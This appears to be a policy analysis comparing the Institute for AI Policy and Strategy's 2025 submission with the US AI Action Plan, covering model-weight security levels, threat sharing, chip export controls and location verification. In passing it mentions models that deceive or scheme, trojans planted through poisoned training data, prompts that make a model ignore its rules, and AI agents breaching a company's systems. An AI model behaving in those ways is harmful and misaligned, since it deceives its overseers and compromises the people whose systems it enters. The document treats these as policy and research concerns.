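# IAPS recommendations for the 2025 US AI Action Plan

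## What the White House asked for and what IAPS sent

America's AI Action Plan sets out the second Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence. The White House published it on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", four months after closing a public call for proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit that researches US AI policy, answered the call with a 14-page submission on 14 March 2025. IAPS asked the government to protect American AI systems and the companies that build them, keep advanced chips away from China and other adversaries, and develop the capacity to test powerful models and respond to sudden threats.

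### From executive order to public request

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of the country's security, its economy and people's well-being. The order gave his science adviser, his special advisor for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to write a plan to achieve this (Federal Register, 2025). They also had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump did not specify what should replace it.

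On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for input on the AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) allowed any person or institution to send one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. OSTP listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to intellectual property and export controls, and encouraged respondents to propose "concrete AI policy actions". It wanted the Plan to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and said the Biden order had imposed such requirements. OSTP promised only to consider the comments, and respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution".

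### Who IAPS is and who pays for it

IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) names no authors, only a contact, Jenny Marron, then the institute's director of policy and engagement. *Shaping America's AI Future*, a summary on IAPS's website, credits nine contributors. The submission's footnotes cite earlier research by six of them. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne had studied location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. Erich Grunewald had asked whether consumer graphics chips undermine export controls. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon had worked with others on an early warning system for advanced AI. The other three contributors are Peter Wildeford, Amanda El-Dakhakhni and Chris Covino. Much of the submission condenses work IAPS did in 2024.

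IAPS states in its submission that it accepts no funding "that could compromise the integrity of its research". It specifies on its governance page that it takes no money from for-profit organizations and is funded by grants from nonprofit philanthropies and gifts from individuals. Rethink Priorities, a California think tank, is IAPS's fiscal sponsor, runs its operations and oversees it through its own board.

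These rules exclude AI developers and chipmakers, which matters because IAPS recommends rules on both, but they allow funders with their own views on AI. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $2,916,898 for IAPS, and Open Philanthropy (2024) reports a further $828,049 in April 2024. Both grants were general support for salaries and running costs, and both came from a program on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". IAPS can fairly claim independence from industry, but a good part of its money came from a funder that already considered advanced AI dangerous enough to fund work on it.

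### The argument of the submission

IAPS based its case on three premises, one of them about China. It wrote that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had built frontier models (models among the most capable in existence at a given time) that put them only about six months behind the American leaders. It gave no source or method for the figure. It attributed the narrow gap to the weakness of the 2022 export controls. That explanation is important because DeepSeek's success could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. The Center for Data Innovation, quoted in a round-up of the responses by the online law and policy journal Just Security, held that the controls hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress".

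IAPS also expected "continued major breakthroughs" while Trump was in office, though it acknowledged that experts disagree about the timing. Later events support this expectation. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the administration was worried enough about one American model to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to it.

The remaining premise was that federal effort should go where the market leaves a gap, and IAPS named national security, fundamental research and standards. For example, a company can hire excellent security engineers, but it has no spies abroad and no classified knowledge of nuclear weapons to test a model against.

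IAPS derived three goals from these premises. The first, building trust in American AI, takes up about half the pages. Hospitals, carmakers and utilities will buy AI only if it is secure and reliable, so IAPS asked for research money and for standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. This goal also includes protection against theft, especially of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

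The second goal is to deny adversaries advanced computing. IAPS argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, cannot catch smugglers, spot technical loopholes and lead foreign coalitions by itself. IAPS wanted the intelligence agencies and the State Department to help. The third goal is to understand what new models can do and to respond quickly when their capabilities are alarming.

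The case for that last goal is that capabilities may jump from one model to the next within months, while good tests, cleared staff and working contacts with developers take much longer to put together. IAPS described the science of AI evaluation as still in its infancy. A government that waits for proof of danger before building these means will therefore have the proof before it can act on it. Building them early gives it what IAPS called "optionality", meaning that it can decide later whether to act, without committing to any rule in the meantime. Better information may even show that a proposed regulation is unnecessary.

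The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but IAPS set no threshold at which testing should lead to anything further, and an option is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it. In its own answer to the White House, Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, also wanted the government to build testing capacity first, but it added that developers should be required to test their systems if evidence of critical national security risks emerged.

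IAPS had reason to stop short of that, because it was tailoring its recommendations to an administration that wanted dominance and light regulation. It quoted the order's policy sentence back to the White House, said it shared "the President's vision" of AI as an opportunity, and asked for specialized skill "rather than headcount". Nearly all its recommendations are for federal agencies to carry out. Companies would mostly receive help, guidance and invitations to voluntary tests. The main exceptions concern China, such as wider chip controls and reports from cloud providers on their Chinese customers. IAPS was even willing to have the US AI Safety Institute, the model-testing office that NIST had set up under Biden, restructured or replaced, as long as its functions continued somewhere.

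On IAPS's website, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes the institute's subject as extending to "potential AGI and superintelligence", meaning machines that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Neither term appears in the submission, but the concern does, since IAPS wanted NIST to write standards for testing whether models deceive, scheme or automate AI research. Someone who worries only about Chinese hackers could support most of the list, and so could someone who worries about losing control of AI.

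### What the White House published

The Plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. These do not match IAPS's three goals. For instance, the infrastructure pillar covers security standards for data centers and the response to AI incidents, as well as power lines and permits.

Each section ends with a list of recommended actions, many with a lead agency. Agencies are to "create" some things but only to "explore", "consider" or "encourage" others, according to the copy of the plan in the policy archive AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House counted more than 90 federal actions, as Steakin (2025) reported for ABC News in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*. The Wilson Center counted 103, probably because it split compound items.

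None of the Plan's 103 items has the force of law. The privacy association IAPP calls the Plan an advisory document with no direct authority over federal agencies, unlike the three executive orders that Trump issued alongside it, on "woke AI", data center permits and AI exports. Dean Ball, who organized the drafting, called it "more of a report" in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The agencies therefore decided what to do with each item. By the Wilson Center's count, they had completed seven items and partly carried out 54 by 27 August 2026. Nine more were in progress, and there was too little public information to judge the other 33.

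Large parts of the Plan have no counterpart in the submission. The White House wanted a bigger electricity grid, federal land for data centers and exemptions from environmental review. It wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk guidelines. It also wanted agencies to consider a state's AI laws before giving that state AI money. IAPS offered nothing on energy supply, ideological bias or state laws, and its only comment on permitting was a general wish for pilot programs that remove regulatory barriers. It had 15 pages and kept to what it had researched. The share of the Plan that resembles the submission would therefore be low and would mean very little. The comparison makes sense only if it starts from what IAPS asked for and checks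 how much of that appears in the Plan.

### Why a match does not prove influence

IAPS was one of thousands of respondents. The best count is in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank on innovation policy. IFP used AI to sort all 10,068 published submissions. About 93% came from individuals, most of them short, angry notes about copyright and artists. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organizations as likely to contain substantive ideas and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 194 concerned export controls and 721 concerned security (the repeated number is a coincidence). Think tanks tended to focus on these two subjects. IFP's summary of the export control proposals includes limits on Nvidia's H20 chip, geolocation for chips and more intelligence for BIS, all of which IAPS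 also requested.

Individual submissions contained similar ideas. IFP sent its own, IFP (2025), and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank on security threats from new technology, sent *Comments in response to the OSTP’s Request for Information* (2025). Both are dated 15 March, a day after IAPS's, and Anthropic's is dated 6 March. In the table, SL4 and SL5 are the two highest of five security levels that the research organization RAND defined for model weights, and a dash means no comparable proposal.

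| Subject | IAPS | Anthropic | IFP | IST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 chip | Control exports | Control exports | Control exports | – |
| Rewards for reporting chip smuggling | Yes, from penalties | – | Yes, from penalties | – |
| Location checks on chips | Feasibility study | – | Condition for larger exports to risky countries | – |
| Security against state hackers | NIST standards at SL4 and SL5 | NIST standards for AI computing clusters | Defense Department pilot cluster at SL4 | Ability to reach SL5 within one to three months |
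| Federal model testing | Center within NIST, new or reformed | Keep the AI Safety Institute | Give the AI Safety Institute a national security mission | – |

IAPS, IFP and IST could have made similar recommendations without copying one another, since all three drew on the same RAND report on model weights. IST also made the same case for "optionality", applied to security. If the Plan includes one of these ideas, its text cannot show whose version the drafters had read, or whether they had read any.

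The way the Plan was drafted makes its ideas even harder to trace. Ball joined OSTP in mid-April, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, a month after comments closed. For most of the process he "held the pen", as he put it, taking in corrections from every agency and settling the conflicts between them. An idea in his draft could have come from a comment, an official or his own earlier work.

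Research on public comments supports the same caution. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) review studies that used computers to compare large numbers of comments, and find "at best weak associations" between what commenters request and what final rules contain. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Those were formal rules, for which the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. OSTP had no comparable duty to explain its choices. Comments can still be useful. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former environmental regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations, and IAPS had supplied many technical recommendations.

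Soon after the Plan appeared, IAPS announced that the Plan "incorporates several priorities" from the submission "and other research". IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* lists six, including export controls with location verification, national security tests of frontier models and sharing information about AI threats. Two of the six, high-security data centers for the military and AI for cyber defense, have no direct counterpart in the submission. For the data centers, IAPS pointed to private conversations and a forthcoming report. The announcement is fair as a claim that the Plan resembles the submission. Anthropic similarly wrote that many of the Plan's recommendations "reflect" its own response, and both claims can be right because the two organizations had asked for several of the same things.

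A measure in the Plan that resembles an IAPS recommendation may still differ from it. IAPS proposed an "AI Center of Excellence", a single expert body at NIST that would evaluate models and write standards. The Plan also contains "AI Centers of Excellence", but these are places around the country where companies and researchers can try out AI tools.

Each measure has four possible outcomes. It is adopted if the White House put essentially the same task into the Plan and gave it to a body able to carry it out. It is adopted in weaker form if the Plan covers the subject but uses a softer verb, narrows the scope or puts a less suitable agency in charge. It is absent if the Plan contains nothing of the kind. It is contradicted by later policy if the government afterwards did the opposite, which can happen even to an adopted measure because the Plan was not binding.

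## Protecting AI developers, model weights and data centers

Running a stolen frontier model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than a cent per thousand words.

IAPS argued for federal protection because a hostile state that obtained an unreleased model would gain its capabilities at a fraction of the cost of developing it. That state could also sabotage American systems or speed up its own research. IAPS expected export controls to give countries that cannot buy enough chips more reason to steal trained models. It also doubted that even the richest companies could hold off state hackers without government help.

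### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. From this they derived five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
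|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
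| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target. Leading states can run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, while SL5 covers the handful they care about most.

Low and high security levels differ most clearly in their protection against an employee with a valid login. SL2 uses guards and encryption to protect the weights from outsiders, but it does not address threats from employees. At SL5, nobody enters the room where the weights are stored unsupervised. The weights have no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers, and strict transfer rules stop even approved staff from taking out large amounts of data.

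The cap on outgoing data at SL4 works because frontier models are so large. If a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy the model, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

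RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies, which supports IAPS's claim that companies cannot do this alone. But RAND warned that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop all attackers, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

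### Standards for weights and for data centers

IAPS wanted NIST to write standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5 for model weights and for other critical assets, such as algorithms and training data. It also wanted agencies to prioritize research on the technology needed to meet those standards.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) similarly tasks the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST with creating technical standards for high-security AI data centers. These centers must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to SL5. However, the White House meant the standards for data centers where the military and intelligence agencies run AI on their own sensitive data, whereas a spy who wants an unreleased model will target the company training it. The White House therefore adopted IAPS's proposal in weaker form,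 with a similar level of protection for a much narrower set of data centers.

The Plan addresses private developers in a separate, vaguer item. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI (the renamed AI Safety Institute) and the intelligence agencies are to "collaborate" with leading companies to help them protect themselves from hackers and disloyal insiders. The item names no standard or service. In IAPS's published reactions to the Plan, its researcher Christopher Covino suggested that the collaboration might include a federal threat-sharing program, specialized teams to test companies' defenses, and faster declassification of relevant intelligence.

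NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with the supercomputers for which NIST already had security guidance. They describe the new threats, including theft of weights by insiders and attacks on the firmware beneath the operating system, and make basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says the draft "implements" the Plan's call for standards. This overstates what the draft does, because Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines. They also leave out the building, the staff, the power and cooling systems and most of the supply chain, which another project is to cover. SL5 depends heavily on all of these except power and cooling.

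In one respect, the draft is nevertheless closer to IAPS's request than the Plan was, because any company may use it voluntarily. NIST guidance does not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve, so the draft is so far mainly useful outside the military, although the Plan's item was about military data centers.

NIST's other work on AI security also starts well below SL4. NIST (2026) assumes in an outline of security controls for predictive AI that an organization already meets the federal "Moderate" baseline, while RAND's SL4 requires the "High" standards of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services.

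A draft SL5 standard exists, but a nonprofit wrote it. The SL5 Task Force, founded in the same month as IAPS's submission, published version 0.1 in March 2026. Its contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years of time and up to $1 billion. It isolates the company's research network from the internet and keeps the weights inside that network in still more isolated "enclaves", where only approved, signed code may run. The task force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

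The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. It leaves open whether companies can vet their own staff well enough or need the government's help. It also says little about algorithms, which IAPS had wanted to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these are harder to guard than weights because an algorithmic idea is spread across code, messages and people's memories, while weights are one large file. A thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to steal an idea.

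### What SL5 would cost

The main objection to SL5 is that it is expensive and slows research. RAND acknowledged that even SL4 requires significant sacrifices in productivity and convenience. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

In the nonprofit's draft, Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one facility and require staff to carry large data transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. They concede that this might rule out training a model across several sites, which would be a major drawback because companies are building data centers for that purpose. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train models together.

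Defenders of SL5 reply that a company doesn't have to work this way yet. The task force wants developers to do the slow preparation now, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Even then, the strictest rules would apply only to models above a capability threshold that the company sets, and AI-run experiments could continue outside the enclaves.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies will underinvest in security because they bear the cost while the whole country benefits. It recommends that the government share the cost, guarantee purchases or build shared facilities. The security measures IAPS recommended included standards and research but no money to help companies comply.

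These replies address cost better than speed. A company that switches to SL5 will probably do research more slowly than a rival that has not, whoever pays for the building. Whether switching is worth the delay depends on how likely theft is, because a lead of several months has little value if another state can copy the model. Preparing early is easier to justify than switching early because it allows the decision to switch to wait until more is known.

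### Critical infrastructure and threat sharing

The federal government recognizes certain sectors, such as energy and finance, as critical infrastructure and assigns each a lead agency. IAPS recommended adding a sector for AI and advanced computing, led by DHS, that would cover AI developers, large cloud companies and chipmakers. It also recommended that the intelligence agencies prioritize finding out which countries were targeting these companies.

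The Plan does not create such a sector. The idea was still only a proposal in August 2026, when a new report called for the designation and proposed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, as the lead agency. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services, tools and resources.

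The missing sector matters for the Plan's main measure on threat sharing. IAPS had asked for classified briefings on cyber threats specifically for AI developers, and for a pilot to protect them modeled on CRISP and CyberSentry, existing programs that check the network traffic of utilities and other critical companies for signs of known attackers. The White House instead called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by DHS, to spread warnings about AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". The center would mainly serve hospitals, banks and power companies that use AI. A developer might join, but the center is not designed to keep spies out of AI companies. The Plan therefore adopts the IAPS proposal in weaker form, supporting threat sharing but for a different audience.

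The AI information-sharing center has made little visible progress. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center does not appear to have launched since.

A voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws has since taken on part of the work. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury to set it up with the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the administration launched it in July. AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share the flaws they discover and avoid duplicating work. It does more for a hospital whose software has a flaw that an AI model can find than for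 the model's developer, whom IAPS wanted the government to warn about foreign hackers.

CISA's role has meanwhile become less certain. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found that the agency was missing from the government's latest AI security project. In November, experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. IAPS had wanted CISA's parent department at the center of this work.

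Companies also worry about the legal risk of sharing threat information. DHS has created a new council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says the council lacks its predecessor's liability protections, which let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Frontier developers would have particular reason to want such protection because they compete directly with one another. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was also nearing expiry in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

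### Research and vulnerability records

Attackers can also sabotage a model by tampering with its training data to plant a trojan, a hidden behavior that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. TrojAI, a program of the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, studies how to detect trojans. IAPS wanted to expand the program beyond detection to a full set of defenses, and to add teams that test models by attacking them at every stage of development. The Plan does not mention TrojAI. It has CAISI look for backdoors in foreign AI systems, which helps American users of Chinese models but does not protect American models from sabotage.

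IAPS also wanted two public records of software flaws updated for AI. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program gives each known flaw an identifier, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity. Both suit ordinary bugs, which usually affect particular versions of a program and disappear with a patch, but a prompt that makes a model ignore its rules is harder to record this way. IAPS asked CISA to adapt the identifier program or build a new one for AI, and NIST to adapt its database. The White House called for less. It wanted agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they know of through existing channels and DHS to issue guidance on fixing them, but it did not require anyone to redesign the records.

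For research more broadly, IAPS supplied a table of five priorities:

- security of hardware and infrastructure
- safety of AI agents, including groups of agents that interact
- cybersecurity for models, including their outputs
- better tests of dangerous capabilities
- understanding how models learn, reason and change as they grow

IAPS wanted OSTP to put critical AI security technologies into the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan and the annual memo on research priorities.

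The Plan uses the strategic plan for this purpose and adds a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The program covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness against inputs designed to mislead a system. This is a substantial commitment to the kind of research IAPS wanted, though the topics only partly overlap. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the program and asked for work on interacting agents, especially where industry neglects it. His colleague Bill Anderson-Samways wanted DARPA to fund hardware and supply chain security too, because the Plan's high-security data centers would need it.

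IAPS also proposed research centers for AI security at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Plan has the department help fund testbeds with a different purpose, where researchers try out new AI systems and prepare them for the market.

### The orders of June 2026

None of the three executive orders that accompanied the Plan dealt with security. Jenny Marron of IAPS wrote at the time that the orders covered only the parts of the Plan that promote AI, and she asked whether the security parts would get orders too. Because agencies had lost money and staff, she expected them to make trade-offs that could leave parts of the Plan undone.

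The security orders came more than ten months later. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the clearinghouse for software flaws. The order also made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But most of its specific measures concern attacks carried out with AI, and few protect AI developers.

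The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed that month and which covers AI in the national security agencies, goes further. Section 4(b) gives his science adviser and budget director 90 days to plan how these agencies will get enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities. This continues the Action Plan's item on government data centers and depends on Congress providing the money.

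Section 4(c) is the closest the government has come to IAPS's argument about private developers. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence, test defenses with the companies, help vet staff, strengthen data centers and join in security research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". Help with vetting would address one of the questions that the nonprofit's SL5 draft left open. The NSA's AI Security Center has the central role that IAPS had intended for DHS. The NSA may suit the task, since it spies on foreign governments and knows how their hackers work. But Section 4(c) doesn't require the agencies to offer any particular service or companies to accept one. The deadline passed in early October.

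### Three tests from autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need to steal the weights. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

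Isolating a network does not protect a model against distillation, because the attacker trains on answers that the company sells. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attacks and recommends, from SL3 upward, limiting how many queries one account can make. An attacker can get around this by opening many accounts. Sharing information would probably help more, since one developer could warn the others about a suspicious pattern of use. IAPS's threat-sharing pilot could have served this purpose, and in NSPM-11 Trump said the new partnerships should counter distillation.

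How much this weakens the case for SL5 depends on how much China gains from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, guarding weights would have done little to keep China further behind. It would still protect models not yet released to customers, which concerned IAPS most.

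The two October cases involved neither distillation nor stolen weights. *OpenAI employee arrested...* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that on 9 October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the accusation is true, the target was conversations between executives, which limits on network traffic cannot protect. The case supports IAPS's decision to ask for standards that cover more than weights.

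In the other case, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights or source code, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. RAND's SL3 already calls for a company's suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. The weights stayed out of reach, as they should when a company keeps them separate from its office systems, but a foreign intelligence service would have far more resources than Cathedral.

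## Keeping advanced chips from adversaries

Anyone who steals or distills an American model still needs chips to run it, and IAPS based its second goal on that need. It cited an estimate that AI companies use 60–80% of their computing power for deployment, or running finished models for users. Reasoning models need even more computing power to run because they work through a problem at length before answering. IAPS concluded that a country short of chips must choose between developing better models and serving more people.

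Suppose a Chinese company uses 70 of its 100 chips to serve customers and 30 for research, and then has only 70 in total. It would have to either stop its research to keep serving everyone or cut its service by more than 40% to protect its research.

### Does a shortage of chips work?

IAPS gave no source for the 60–80% figure, and the share differs widely between companies. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 and only about $2 billion on running models. The argument still holds, because any shortage forces companies to choose how to use their computing, but the share determines how much they can free up by turning users away.

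IAPS also expected controls to hurt deployment immediately and research only after a delay. There is some evidence for the first part. In February 2025, when its models had suddenly become popular, DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its paid service for almost three weeks because it was short of servers. But export controls don't remove chips that a company already owns, so at first they limit growth. Chinese developers can also get around the limit by publishing their model weights so that foreign users can run the models on their own hardware, or by renting American chips in data centers abroad.

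The claim that DeepSeek succeeded because the 2022 controls were weak is largely right about the hardware. Those rules covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it legally in China until the rules changed in October 2023. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Weak controls don't fully explain its success, however. A better rule would have blocked the legal purchase, but 2,048 chips are few enough to smuggle. DeepSeek also benefited from its engineers' skill in working around the slow connections, which no export rule could have taken away.

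Opponents of the controls argue that lost sales leave companies such as Nvidia less to spend on the next generation of chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in spring 2025 when the government restricted its H20 chip. Opponents also argue that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a captive market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, and called the controls a failure.

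The controls do have a cost, but the second argument assumes that China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before the 2022 controls, and when Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Controls probably do increase demand for Huawei's chips, but how many Huawei can supply depends on chipmaking equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict. If China can get around those restrictions, the opponents' case becomes much stronger. IAPS's argument therefore relies on equipment controls, which it said little about.

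### How a chip can show where it is

IAPS asked NIST to commission a feasibility study of delay-based location verification, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne had examined for the institute in 2024. The method does not use GPS. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because signals have a maximum speed, this gives a maximum distance:

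distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds.

A slow reply reveals less about a chip's location than a fast one, because busy networks and indirect cables can cause delays as well as distance. If a reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometers of the server, including in Beijing or in the building next door. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server but not that it is in China, so a late or missing reply is only a reason to send an inspector.

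Near China's borders, the servers have to be close to the buyers. The Chinese city of Nanning is just over 300 kilometers from Hanoi, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds could still be in Nanning. A cautious operator would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. That increases the 500-kilometer radius around Singapore to about 750 kilometers.

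The check depends on keeping the chip's key secret. A smuggler could set up an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Beijing. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each random number to Beijing and wait for the signature, which takes too long, but with a copy it could sign immediately and pass the check. The key must therefore be stored where even the chip's owner cannot read it.

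Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia.

IAPS presented location checks partly as a way to sell more chips. If exporters could show that their chips had stayed in place, the government could allow more sales to riskier destinations such as the Middle East. TechSpot reports that BIS currently has no information about where exported chips are. It also cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, who says timing signals would show which country a chip is in.

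### The industry's objections

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements, starting with a full review of their feasibility. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that tracking would drive foreign buyers away from American technology. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which gave the fear some support. In March 2026 the association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

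"Untested" is no longer accurate. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, says Nvidia has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop." It also points out that the trade groups' demand is circular, because they want proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone may deploy it globally.

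A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows only that a chip can respond quickly, not that the key would stay secure if an attacker owned the chip and had months to work on it in a laboratory. The study and limited pilot that IAPS proposed could test this without delaying everything else.

Nvidia has built part of such a system. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed chips, says the company's representatives were more forthcoming in private. They told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about the safeguards in his bill but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates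 Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not comment.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software can track processors for US government audits, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). This weakens the claim that tracking would be too burdensome. But a smuggler who buys through a shell company is unlikely to install the software, so the rule mainly helps with customers Nvidia already knows.

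### What the Plan kept and what it added

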